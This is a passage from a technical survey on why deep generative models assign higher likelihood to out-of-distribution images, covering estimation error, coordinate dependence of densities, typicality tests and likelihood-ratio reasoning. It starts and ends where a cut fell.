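SPEM scores above 0.9 on all ten pairs, but unlike the other likelihood methods, it benefits from a network trained on ImageNet. Similarity alone matches or beats SPEM on nine pairs, and SPEM leads by 0.0003 on the tenth, SVHN against CIFAR-100. Kim and Yoon say they do not claim that SPEM surpasses similarity alone, and that the fair comparison for their theory is with raw likelihood on the same flow.

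They take the noise-only result as evidence that entropy, not image content, determines a flow's likelihood. The result does show that a flow gives stronger noise a lower likelihood. But it provides little evidence about how the flow treats real images, because the flow receives only a single number about the image, λ. The flow can turn λ into a likelihood but can't add any information about the image. The table is consistent with this, since the noise-only version never beats similarity alone.

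Kim and Yoon report two tests in which the flow might help. The first uses MNIST as normal data and 15 kinds of corrupted digits as OOD data. SPEM did slightly better than similarity on most corruptions that change the entropy, such as altered brightness, and slightly worse on most geometric changes. Its largest gain was 0.009, and its largest loss was 0.020, on rescaled digits.

In the second test, Kim and Yoon replaced the real similarities with random numbers that separate normal from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.76. SPEM then reached 0.816 for SVHN against CIFAR-10, 0.819 against CIFAR-100 and 0.785 against CelebA. It beat the weak similarity score each time, so the flow contributed. But raw likelihood scores at least 0.995 on all three pairs, so adding noise according to a poor similarity score made a nearly perfect detector much worse. They did not run this test on a pair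 where likelihood is reversed, such as CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where SPEM would be most useful.

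## When the model is wrong

Reference models, compressors and added noise change the score but not the fitted model, which never matches the true distribution exactly. Estimation error is any gap between the two. It can come from limited data, imperfect training, or misspecification, where no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true distribution.

Maximum likelihood weights a model's errors in each region by how often normal data occur there, so it barely penalises the model for assigning probability to regions where normal data never occur.

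### One part in ten billion

Let P be a perfect model of the normal source and Q an incoming source. Let M be a nearly perfect model that mixes the two:

M = (1 − ε)P + εQ, with ε = 10^−10

The density of any input under M is at least 1 − ε times its density under P, and at least ε times its density under Q. It follows that

KL(P||M) ≤ −ln(1 − ε) ≈ 10^−10 nats

KL(Q||M) ≤ −ln ε ≈ 23.0 nats

The average negative log-likelihood of a source is its divergence from the model plus its entropy. Under M this is at least H(P) for normal data and at most 23.0 + H(Q) for incoming data. M therefore rates Q's inputs as more likely on average whenever

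H(Q) < H(P) − 23.0

The result holds even if P and Q have no inputs in common. The perfect model P would then give every input from Q a density of zero and detect them all, but M would rank the two sources in the wrong order.

For an image with 3,072 values, 23 nats is about 0.011 bits per dimension. The gap in average likelihood between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under Glow was 1.075 bits per dimension, about a hundred times as large.

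Training provides almost no incentive to remove the fault, because replacing M with P would raise the total log-likelihood of 50,000 training images by at most 0.000005 nats. Sampling would not reveal it either, because only one sample in ten billion comes from Q. At a thousand samples a second, the first sample from Q would take nearly four months to appear on average.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) describes how real models could behave like M. Images from simpler datasets have a low intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways an image can vary and still resemble its neighbours. A model can assign such images a high density even though the region around them holds very little probability, so they never appear in its samples. A detector that combined likelihood with an estimate of this dimension clearly outperformed likelihood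 alone. This explanation does not settle whether the high density is a mistake.

### The case for estimation error

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue that a model trained on CIFAR-10 is wrong if it gives house numbers a high density. They start from the support of a source, the set of inputs it can produce. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the source of CIFAR-10, even after infinitely many draws. If the supports of the two sources do not overlap, the true density of CIFAR-10 is zero at every house number. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath acknowledge that nobody can test the assumption that the supports do not overlap.

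Some evidence suggests that the supports are disjoint. Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, found that a flat boundary completely separates FashionMNIST from MNIST. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a network with only three hidden units classified 95.6 and 99.1 percent of images correctly. But easy separation does not prove that the supports are disjoint, because two Gaussians with distant centres are just as easy to separate and each has positive density at every point.

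Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also argue that overlapping supports would have implausible consequences. One is that no method could separate the two datasets perfectly. That does follow, but it is a weak argument against overlap, since an overlap of one image in a billion would barely limit a detector.

Another consequence is that a wrong model could detect anomalies better than the right one. In one experiment, a published Glow model served as the true source, and a second Glow was trained on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45. Yet it separated the first model's samples from CelebA faces with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density. The result is odd, but AUROC depends on both datasets while the model's fit depends on only one, so the result is hardly a reason to rule out overlap between the two distributions.

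Their strongest argument is that the error can be small. Suppose the normal source produces a million outcomes with equal probability, and an OOD source produces a smaller set of outcomes, none of which the normal source produces. The model moves a little probability from the normal outcomes to the OOD ones, so that each OOD outcome has a probability of one in a million and each normal outcome has slightly less.

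| OOD outcomes | Probability moved | Average negative log-likelihood of normal data |
|---|---|---|
| None (true model) | 0 | 13.8155 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 13.8255 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 13.8165 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 13.8156 |

A smaller error can reverse the ranking when the out-of-distribution (OOD) set is smaller. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think image sets may differ in size because far more combinations of pixels make a textured pattern than a smooth one.

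This example is the mixture M again, with an entropy of ln 1,000,000 for the normal source and at most ln 10,000 for the other. It also shows that estimation error and the entropy gap can combine. A small error makes the divergence finite, and the entropy gap is then larger than the divergence.

Models that fit normal data equally well can differ completely in the likelihoods they assign to out-of-distribution (OOD) data. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained RealNVP, a normalizing flow, to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another. It separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN clearly, so the flow had the capacity to tell them apart. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath did the same with PixelCNN++ and found that the likelihood of the normal images did not fall.

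Kirichenko and colleagues prove a more general version. For any bounded density, finite training set and finite list of other inputs, there is another density that matches the first at every training point and is arbitrarily high at every listed input. They construct it by keeping the original density in tiny balls around the training points and moving the remaining probability into tiny balls around the listed inputs.

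Training a flow to assign low likelihood to one out-of-distribution dataset did not enable it to detect others. For example, a flow trained to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA still assigned similar likelihoods to SVHN and CIFAR-10.

### The case that the model may be right

*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) argued that a model can assign anomalies a higher likelihood than normal data even when it fits well. A good model of a high-dimensional source can give its highest density to inputs that the source almost never produces, just as a high-dimensional Gaussian is densest at its centre but almost never produces samples near it. In that case, the problem is using likelihood as the score.

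To support this, Wang and colleagues took models whose likelihoods fail to detect anomalies and scored images by their residuals instead. A residual is a pixel's actual value minus the average PixelCNN++ predicts for it. If the model is correct, the residuals of normal images are uncorrelated, so the researchers measured the correlation between residuals at different vertical distances and flagged images where it was high. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and SVHN as OOD, the AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.16 for likelihood. With CelebA as normal data, it was 0.93, compared with 0.15 for likelihood.

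The models therefore contained information that likelihood did not use. But the test requires only accurate predictions of averages, and a model can make these while its density is badly wrong elsewhere. The result supports the models' averages but does not test the rest of the density, which is the part in dispute.

Wang and colleagues also fitted a plain multivariate Gaussian to the pixels of CIFAR-10. Its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.02 on SVHN, so the reversal can occur without a deep network. However, a Gaussian is a poor model of photographs, so its failure does not show what a correct model would do. The result also conflicts with that of Just and Ghosal, who report an AUROC of 1.0 for a full-covariance Gaussian on the same pair of datasets. Differences in how the two teams prepared the images may explain the conflict, but neither figure is strong evidence until someone reconciles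 them.

### An observation that would separate the two views

When a model assigns high density to OOD inputs, whether the problem is the model or the score depends on the true density of the normal source at those inputs. If the true density is low, the model is wrong. If it is also high, the model is right and the problem is the score.

Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so Wang and colleagues trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the true source. This gave them a lower bound on the true log density of any image. They then trained a PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model on 80,000 of the VAE's samples. The energy-based model learns a score for each image that serves as an unnormalised log density. They made outliers by setting half of the VAE's latent vector to zero and decoding the result.

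These outliers had a higher density under the true source than its ordinary images did, so both trained models were correct to assign them a higher density too. The energy-based model separated the two groups much less than the true density did. Someone who expected outliers to have low likelihood would have preferred this model, even though it was less accurate than the other on this point.

The experiment proves that a reversal can be right, but it doesn't show that the reversal for house numbers is right. Its outliers were inside the source's support by design, because a latent vector with zeros in half its positions is a possible, if very unlikely, draw from the VAE's prior. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath doubt that the same is true of CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

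If estimation error causes the reversal, it might shrink as models improve, so better models offer a test on real photographs, though only a partial one. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained flow-matching models, which learn a velocity at each point and follow it from noise to images. The likelihood of a model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.105 on SVHN, compared with 0.055 for the Glow model of Kirichenko and colleagues. The reversal therefore also occurs in a modern kind of model. Estimation error could still be the cause, because, as in the mixture M, an error of one part in ten billion would be enough to sustain the reversal.

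Both views in this dispute give a reason not to use raw likelihood as the score for these image pairs. They imply different remedies, because a better model would help only if the model is at fault. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, points out that some failures occur even with perfect density estimation.

### Flows that learn local pixel patterns

If training doesn't determine the density a model assigns to unfamiliar inputs, the model's design must determine it. Kirichenko and colleagues traced how this happens in flows built from coupling layers, such as RealNVP and Glow.

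A coupling layer leaves some of the pixels unchanged and feeds them to a neural network. For each remaining pixel x, the network outputs a shift t and a log scale s, and the layer replaces x with (x + t) × e^s. The log-likelihood includes the sum of all the s values, so training pushes s up. But a large s also magnifies x + t, which moves the latent value away from the centre of the prior. A large s therefore raises the likelihood only where −t predicts x accurately. In a flow with a single layer and the best choice of s, making the prediction error ten times smaller adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, per predicted pixel to the log-likelihood.

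The standard layers of a flow hide pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so the network can predict each hidden pixel from its immediate neighbours. A pixel surrounded by black is probably black, in handwritten digits as well as in clothing. A flow trained on FashionMNIST therefore predicts MNIST pixels well and gives the digits a high likelihood. This kind of prediction works best on smooth images, which helps to explain why simple images score so highly.

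Hiding whole halves of the image instead revealed another mechanism. The first layer had to predict the bottom half from the top, and did so poorly. The next two layers reproduced their hidden halves almost perfectly, even for digits, although the flow was trained only on clothing and could not have learned to infer one half of a digit from the other. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer decoded it.

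Kirichenko and colleagues then changed the design to hinder both mechanisms. With a cycle mask, information about one quarter of the image must pass through several layers before it can help predict that quarter. A bottleneck compresses the network's internal signal into a few numbers, so the network can't simply copy its input. The table shows which dataset had the higher average likelihood.

| Design of RealNVP | Trained on FashionMNIST, tested on MNIST | Trained on CelebA, tested on SVHN |
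|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard mask | MNIST | SVHN |
| Half-image mask | MNIST, by less | SVHN, by less |
| Cycle mask | FashionMNIST | SVHN, slightly |
| Narrow bottleneck | FashionMNIST | SVHN, slightly |

The changes corrected the ranking for clothing and nearly closed the gap for faces. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath note that such redesigns lower the likelihood. A developer who chooses between designs by their fit to normal data would therefore reject the ones that detect anomalies better.

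Changing the input had a larger effect. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on 1,792 features per image, taken from a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.060 on pixels to 0.733 on features, and it exceeded 0.999 for every other pairing of CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN. There are more than half as many features as pixel values (3,072), so high dimension alone cannot explain the failure on pixels. However, the features also carry information from ImageNet's labels, which the pixel model did not have.

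The same kind of flow worked without such help on two sets of particle-physics measurements, with 15 and 50 features per event. It assigned higher likelihoods to the normal class on average in all four tests, with AUROCs between 0.707 and 0.876.

Coupling layers cannot be the whole cause, because PixelCNN, VAEs and flow-matching models have none and still show the reversal. PixelCNN also predicts each pixel from earlier ones nearby, so these models may share a reliance on local patterns.

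### A single-peaked prior for clustered data

The prior can also introduce errors. Most flows and VAEs use a standard Gaussian, which has one peak, but pictures of clothing fall into separate clusters, such as trousers and shoes. A flow maps the latent space to the data continuously and invertibly, so it can stretch the Gaussian but cannot split it, and some density has to remain between the clusters.

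*Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) demonstrated this with two clusters of points in a plane. With a standard Gaussian prior, the flow gave an average log-likelihood of −3.25 to normal points and −4.87 to a tight group of OOD points that barely overlapped with either cluster. With a two-peaked prior, the OOD points' average fell to −40.11.

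They then trained on two FashionMNIST classes, trousers and sneakers, and assigned each class to its own peak. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits, so a higher figure is better for detection.

| Training data and prior | VAE | Glow |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes, one peak | 1,648 | 1,372 |
| Trousers only, one peak | 1,977 | 1,792 |
| Sneakers only, one peak | 1,578 | 1,595 |
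| Both classes, two peaks | 2,822 | 2,680 |

The two-peaked prior made the digits much less likely and corrected the ranking. Removing the mismatch between clusters and prior is not enough to explain this gain. A single class of clothing should suit a single-peaked prior well, yet models trained on one class still gave the digits a much higher likelihood than the two-peaked models did. Kamoi and Kobayashi also attribute the gain to the separation of the peaks, which pushed the digits out of the high-density parts of the latent space.

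The method scales badly because it needs class labels or a clustering step before training, and even a single class of CIFAR-10 was too varied for it. On a small subset of two clusters of CIFAR-10 images, the two-peaked prior lowered the likelihood of SVHN, but only slightly when the model was Glow.

### The wrong tails

A model can also match the centre of the data but assign the wrong probability to extreme values. Suppose normal data follow a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, whose density falls exponentially with distance from the centre. The best-fitting Gaussian has the same mean and variance, but its density falls exponentially with the square of the distance. The divergence from the data to this Gaussian is only 0.072 nats.

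The Gaussian predicts a value more than 5 from the centre once in 1.7 million draws, but the data produce one about once in 1,180. An analyst who used the model alone to set a threshold at that distance would get almost 1,500 times as many false alarms as planned.

In one dimension the scores are still in the correct order, because both densities fall steadily with distance. With many independent dimensions of this kind, the order can be wrong. For example, an input with a value of 5 in one dimension and zeros elsewhere has the same density under the Gaussian as an input with a value of 1 in each of 25 dimensions and zeros elsewhere, because their squared values have the same sum. The true log-density of the first is 28 nats higher, so the Gaussian overstates how unusual a single large value is compared with many moderate ones.

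The typical set is also too narrow. In 100 such dimensions, the Gaussian's log-likelihood has the right average on the real data, but its standard deviation is 11.2 nats instead of the 7.1 the model predicts. A two-sided test designed for 5 percent false alarms would flag roughly a fifth of normal inputs. Setting the threshold from held-out normal data corrects the false alarm rate but does not correct the order of the scores.

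The tails of the likelihood distribution also cause problems with photographs. When Bomatter and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with SVHN, CIFAR-10 images had both the highest and the lowest likelihoods. The highest belonged to images with plain backgrounds, which a typicality test flagged as more anomalous than any of the house numbers in SVHN.

The tails of the prior matter for the same reason. Kamoi and Kobayashi tried a prior whose density falls exponentially with the fourth power of distance. With variance 1, its log density at a distance of 5 is −72.5, compared with −13.4 for a Gaussian. Two peaks of this shape lowered the likelihood of OOD digits at much smaller separations than two Gaussian peaks did. Changing the separation had little effect on the likelihood of normal test images, so the fit to normal data was almost no help in choosing the separation.

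### Checking the fit

**Held-out likelihood** is the average log-likelihood of normal data that the model did not train on. A value well below the training average indicates overfitting, and comparing values across models shows which fits better on average. Held-out likelihood is a poor guide to detection, though, because a model that fits normal data better can be worse at detecting anomalies. Just and Ghosal trained three flows on FashionMNIST, with average test log-likelihoods of 613, 1,749 and 1,906. Their AUROCs on MNIST were 0.918, 0.735 and 0.5, respectively.

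A grossly wrong model can still have a high log-likelihood. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) considers a mixture that draws 1 percent of its samples from an excellent model and 99 percent from noise. The mixture's log-likelihood is at most 4.61 nats per image below the excellent model's, while real models of CIFAR-10 can differ by thousands of nats. Log-likelihood also depends heavily on fine detail in the images. *Autoregressive Generative Modeling with Noise Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2022) reports that adding noise almost invisible to the eye drastically changes the average log-likelihood, and that much of the advantage of newer models disappears once the test images contain such noise.

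Looking at samples would expose that mixture, because 99 in every 100 would be noise, but it cannot reliably expose rare faults. If 1,000 samples all look right, the analyst can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 0.3 percent of samples are faulty. If 0.3 percent of the model's samples came from an OOD source, that source would be within 5.8 nats of the model. Good samples can also come from a model that has memorised its training images and gives new ones almost no density. Poor samples are more informative. The KLODS paper attributes the method's failure on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 to an inability to generate recognisable images.

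**Testing representations against the prior** shows where a flow fits badly and by how much. If the flow is right, the latent values of a normal image look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. Bomatter and colleagues treat the 3,072 latent values of one image as a sample and compute two statistics. The first, the Anderson-Darling statistic, compares the sorted values with those expected from a Gaussian. The second statistic measures how unevenly the values' variation is spread over spatial frequencies, which reveals repeating patterns.

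The researchers built the test to detect anomalies, and it reached an AUROC of 0.946 in distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN. It also revealed a fault in their model. Large patches of plain background remained visible in the latent values, even for CIFAR-10 images, so the model had not learned to turn those patches into noise. They suspect the network's architecture is the cause.

These statistics can miss dependence that leaves no repeating pattern and doesn't change the overall distribution of values. More fundamentally, invertible functions preserve KL divergence, so under the mixture M the latent vectors of normal data would be within 10^−10 nats of the prior. No such test could detect the fault from any feasible number of normal images.

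**Agreement across retrained models** can reveal errors that depend on the random start of training or on which images were in the training set, but not errors that every model shares. Bomatter and colleagues trained five flow-matching models on CIFAR-10 and found that their likelihoods varied about as much for CIFAR-10 images as for SVHN images. WAIC, which relies on this variation, had an AUROC of 0.332.

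Flow-matching models may agree unusually well. Briq, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *The Amazing Stability of Flow Matching*, trained two models on separate halves of a set of celebrity faces and started both from the same noise. The resulting faces were nearly identical, with an average similarity of 0.69 on a face-recognition measure, compared with 0.34 for unrelated pairs. The models shared no training images, so their agreement must come from other things they had in common, which include the architecture and training method as well as the source of the data.

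*Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching* (2026) reports that the paths from noise to image barely move when most of the training data is removed, as long as the removal leaves no holes in the distribution. Removing a whole group of images can leave such a hole, so an analyst can learn more by leaving out one known group at a time, such as one scanner or one hospital, than by retraining on random subsets. If the likelihoods of the omitted group change sharply, the model's scores for other groups missing from the training data are suspect too.

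## When the model is right and the score still fails

Even when a model's density equals the true density of the normal source, the likelihood it assigns to an input depends on the coordinates used to describe that input. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this dependence can make such a model fail to detect anomalies, even in one-dimensional data.

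### One measurement on two scales

Suppose the natural logarithm of a hormone's concentration follows a standard Gaussian in healthy people, and two patients have concentrations of 1 and 0.2. On the logarithmic scale their values are 0 and −1.61, with densities of 0.399 and 0.109, so the patient with the lower concentration looks more unusual. Dividing each density by the concentration converts it to the original scale and gives 0.399 and 0.546. Now the patient with the higher concentration looks more unusual, although the blood samples are the same.

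Taking logarithms changes the ranking because it stretches the scale more at low concentrations than at high ones. Converting centimetres to millimetres stretches the scale equally everywhere, so it doesn't change the ranking.

A more drastic change of scale removes the ranking altogether. Let F(x) be the cumulative distribution function of the normal data, which is the probability of a value at or below x, and describe each input by u = F(x). The slope of F at x is the density p(x), so F stretches the space around x by a factor of p(x). The change-of-variables formula divides the density by this factor:

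density of u = p(x) / p(x) = 1

For a standard Gaussian, the change looks like this:

| x | Density of x | u = F(x) | Density of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.977 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0000015 | 0.9999997 | 1 |

If the analyst transforms a continuous variable with its own cumulative distribution function, every input gets a density of 1. An input that was five standard deviations from the mean then has the same density as one that was at the mean. The typicality test also fails, because every input's log density is zero and so is the entropy. With several variables, the analyst can transform them one at a time, using each variable's distribution given the earlier ones, and every input again gets a density of 1.

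Le Lan and Dinh also show how to produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. To change the density at each input x from its original value p(x) to a chosen value s(x), they stretch one coordinate around x by a factor of p(x)/s(x) and leave the others unchanged. The function s must be continuous and stay above some positive number. They warn that someone could use this construction to manipulate a detector's results without changing the model.

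Even if a flow maps normal data to a fixed prior, such as a standard Gaussian, the densities do not settle which inputs are unusual. In two or more dimensions, a continuous and invertible change of coordinates can preserve the whole distribution and still swap the densities of any two inputs. The construction spreads the data evenly over a cube, stretching the cube if necessary to fit a ball centred halfway between the two inputs. It then rotates the ball. The rotation is a half-turn at the inputs' distance from the centre and fades to zero at the ball's surface. This swaps the inputs and keeps the data evenly spread, so reversing the earlier steps restores the Gaussian.

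### Why divergence and likelihood ratios survive

A change of coordinates multiplies an input's density by the same factor under every distribution, so the ratio of two densities stays the same. KL divergence is the average logarithm of such a ratio, so it doesn't change either. KLODS relies on this property.

Let the normal source P be N(0, 1) and the incoming source Q be N(2, 1). The table gives each quantity in nats.

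| Quantity | In x | In u = F(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from Q to P | 2 | 2 |
| Entropy of Q | 1.42 | −2 |
| Average negative log-likelihood of Q under P | 3.42 | 0 |
| Average negative log-likelihood of normal data under P | 1.42 | 0 |

Only the entropy changes. In the new coordinates it exactly cancels the divergence, as it did for the loaded die, so likelihood can no longer separate the sources. The likelihood ratio still can, because it is the same in both coordinate systems. At x = 3, for example, the density under Q is e⁴, or about 55, times the density under P in either system.

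### Are some coordinates natural?

Le Lan and Dinh argue that people chose pixel values as coordinates for images with other purposes in mind. Manufacturers tune the colour response of cameras, software adjusts the range of brightness, and the makers of CIFAR-10 and SVHN shrank their pictures to an arbitrary size. This is their answer to a defender of likelihood who might say that pixel values are the natural coordinates for images and that nobody describes photographs by their cumulative probabilities.

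Le Lan and Dinh propose the principle that, with unlimited data, a detector should give the same result for two equivalent descriptions of an object. They argue by analogy with classification, where a picture of a cat keeps its label whether it is stored as a bitmap or in another format. The principle is persuasive if being anomalous is a fact about the object. Someone could still define an anomaly as a point of low density in stated coordinates, but they would need a reason for choosing those coordinates.

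One of their examples uses pixel colours with a known distribution. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The black shades fill a region of colour space 1,000 times as large as the white region, so black and white have the same density, about 0.001. The grey has a density of 0.0001. A density detector therefore flags the grey pixels and accepts the white ones, although a person looking at the picture would pick out the white.

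The person's judgement depends on treating the black shades as one group, because any single shade of black is as rare as white. Li and colleagues make a similar point with a dataset of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common, and the breeds within each species are equally common, a model of breeds gives each dog breed a probability 100 times lower than each cat breed. A model that records only the species would be more useful for detecting other animals.

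Discrete data have only part of this problem. Relabelling the outcomes reversibly doesn't change their probabilities, but the choice of categories still matters, as in the example of the dogs and cats. The problem doesn't arise for inputs that the normal source cannot produce, because a density of zero stays zero in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh, however, assume that the density is positive everywhere, and point out that even slight Gaussian noise would make the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlap.

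### Improbable and surprising events

Even when coordinates do not matter, a low probability does not by itself indicate an anomaly. Any particular hand of 13 playing cards has a probability of about one in 635 billion, yet every deal produces a hand this unlikely.

In 1948 the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed a surprise index to separate rare events from surprising ones. *A surprising result about surprise index* (2024) gives the formula. If outcome i has probability pᵢ, its index is

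Sᵢ = (sum of all the squared probabilities) / pᵢ

The index divides the average probability of the outcome that occurs by the probability of the actual outcome. When all outcomes are equally likely, the index is 1. For example, a particular sequence of 20 fair coin flips has a probability of about one in a million, but its index is 1. A winning lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance has an index of about a million, because the usual outcome, losing, was almost certain.

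Getting 20 heads in a row would make anyone suspicious because, unlike a typical mixed sequence, it suggests a two-headed coin. Yet the index gives both sequences a score of 1. For any one model its numerator is constant, so it ranks outcomes exactly as likelihood does. *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, by Maguire, Moser and colleagues, defines a surprising observation as one that undermines an existing model by implying a different cause.

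### Does evidence need a rival?

If a hypothesis rules out an observation and the observation occurs, the hypothesis is false. Logicians call this argument modus tollens. In *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, the philosopher Elliott Sober argues that it has no probabilistic version, because a hypothesis can make an observation very improbable and still be probable itself. A fair coin gives every sequence of 20 flips a probability of about one in a million, so a rule that rejected any hypothesis that made the observation this improbable would reject the fair coin whatever sequence occurred. Sober concludes that when hypotheses only assign probabilities, an observation can favour one over another but cannot count against one alone.

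The statistician Richard Royall defended a similar view, with the likelihood ratio as the measure of evidence. In one of his examples, a treatment succeeds in nine of 17 patients, and the old treatment's success rate was about 0.2. A rate of 0.2 would produce nine or more successes only 0.26 percent of the time, so an ordinary significance test rejects it. The result is 4 times as likely under a rate of 0.8 as under 0.2, but it is also 22 times as likely under 0.2 as under 0.9. On Royall's view, the data are evidence for or against 0.2 only in comparison with another specific rate. Critics object that researchers often want to test 0.2 against every higher rate at once, and "higher than 0.2" has no single likelihood.

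One argument for significance tests without a stated rival hypothesis is that they fix the false alarm rate in advance. Before seeing the result, the analyst chooses a set of results that would rarely occur if the tested hypothesis were true, and rejects the hypothesis if the result falls in that set. If the set contains 5 percent of normal inputs, the detector raises false alarms on 5 percent of normal inputs, whatever the anomalies are like. Widaman notes that people have long portrayed such tests as deductive reasoning, most closely modus tollens, but this guarantee does not depend on that portrayal. Analysts can also use the test when nobody can describe a rival hypothesis, as is usual in anomaly detection.

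Significance tests also protect against rival hypotheses that someone invents after seeing the data. The statistician George Barnard observed in 1972 that one such rival is always available, the hypothesis that things had to turn out exactly as they did. For a discrete input, this hypothesis is the point mass on the observed input, and its divergence from the model is the negative log-likelihood. That score therefore measures the evidence for a hypothesis that fits every input perfectly but predicts nothing. The G-test also takes its rival from the data, but it accounts for how large the likelihood ratio becomes by chance.

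Without a rival, the false alarm rate does not determine which results a test should reject. Le Lan and Dinh point out that infinitely many sets contain 95 percent of the normal data. For a standard Gaussian, 5 percent of draws fall more than 1.96 from zero, and another 5 percent fall within 0.063 of zero. If anomalies follow N(2, 1), rejecting the tails catches 52 percent of them and rejecting the centre catches 0.7 percent. If anomalies instead follow a Gaussian around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, rejecting the centre catches 47 percent and rejecting the tails catches practically none. The analyst can control false alarms without a rival, but needs at least a rough idea of what the anomalies look like to catch them.

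### Bishop's uniform alternative

Bishop's 1994 proposal to reject low-density inputs looks like a method without a rival. Le Lan and Dinh point out that it amounts to a likelihood ratio whose rival is a uniform distribution. If the rival gives every input the same density c, the log ratio of rival to model is

log c − log p(x)

Since c is the same for every input, this score ranks inputs exactly as low likelihood does.

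This is also why the choice of coordinates matters. A uniform distribution over hormone concentrations is not uniform over their logarithms, so changing the scale changes the rival distribution. In the coordinates u = F(x), the normal source is uniform, so the rival and the model are the same distribution and no input is evidence for one over the other. Calling a coordinate system natural for anomaly detection means assuming that anomalies are spread evenly over it. That assumption may be reasonable for a broken sensor that returns random readings across its range.

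For images, a uniform rival produces random noise, and each pixel value takes 8 bits to encode because it has 256 possible levels. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 needed far fewer bits for both photographs and house numbers, so the log-likelihood ratio of the normal source to noise averages about 13,900 bits for photographs and 17,200 bits for house numbers. These scores correctly show that house numbers look even less like random noise than photographs do, but they don't help tell the two apart.

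### Better models, worse detectors

Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to generative models, which supply only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. They illustrate the problem with normal data from N(0, 1), anomalies from N(2, 1), and a model N(μ, 1) whose mean can vary.

Let X be a random normal input and Y a random anomaly. Under the true model, with μ = 0, the anomaly score rises with distance from zero, so the AUROC is the probability that |Y| is greater than |X|. This happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. Both are Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 2, and they are independent. Each is positive with probability Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.414) = 0.921, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The AUROC is the probability that both are positive plus the probability that both are negative:

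0.921² + 0.079² = 0.849 + 0.006 = 0.855

As μ moves towards minus infinity, almost every input lies to the right of the model's mean, so the score ranks inputs by x. The AUROC approaches the probability that Y is greater than X, which is 0.921. The detector improves even though the divergence from the normal data to the model grows without limit.

The same calculation for other values of μ, and for anomalies on the other side, shows where the improvement comes from.

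| Mean of the model | Divergence from normal data to model | AUROC, anomalies from N(2, 1) | AUROC, anomalies from N(−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true model) | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.919 |
| Towards −∞ | Infinite | 0.921 | 0.079 |

The models with means of −1 and 1 fit the normal data equally well, but the first detects anomalies at 2 almost as well as possible and the second does no better than chance. Moving the mean to the left helps only because the anomalies are on the right, so it in effect adds knowledge about the anomalies to a model that is supposed to describe normal data. An analyst with that knowledge could keep the true model and use the likelihood ratio, whose logarithm is 2x − 2. The ratio ranks inputs by x and reaches an AUROC of 0.921, the best possible for these two sources. If anomalies are equally likely to come from either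 side, the true model's likelihood gives the best possible ranking, with an AUROC of 0.855.

Typicality tests involve a similar choice of feature, which depends on which anomalies matter. Li and colleagues note that the test for a high-dimensional Gaussian could use the average of an input's coordinates instead of its distance from the centre. In 100 dimensions, a vector of zeros has a typical average but a very atypical length. A vector of ones has a typical length of 10, but its average is ten standard deviations from zero.

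Three experiments by Li and colleagues look for the same conflict in trained models:

- **Gaussian mixtures.** They fitted one Gaussian per ImageNet class to the features of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix. The likelihood of ImageNet test images fell, while the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the training data, rose at every step.
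- **RealNVP.** They trained flows of various sizes on CelebA faces and tested them on CIFAR-10. The models with the worst fit were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point a better fit lowered the AUROC.
- **A diffusion transformer.** This image generator, trained on ImageNet, detected pictures from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, reasonably well. It failed badly on a set of textures. The score was the diffusion loss, and the model could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately without ever having trained on them.

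These results show that, in practice, a better fit does not guarantee better detection. They do not show how a perfect model would perform, because none of the three models is perfect and a diffusion loss only approximates a bound on the likelihood. Only the one-dimensional example, where the true density is known, shows a correct model detecting anomalies less well than a wrong one.

### What normal data alone can teach a detector

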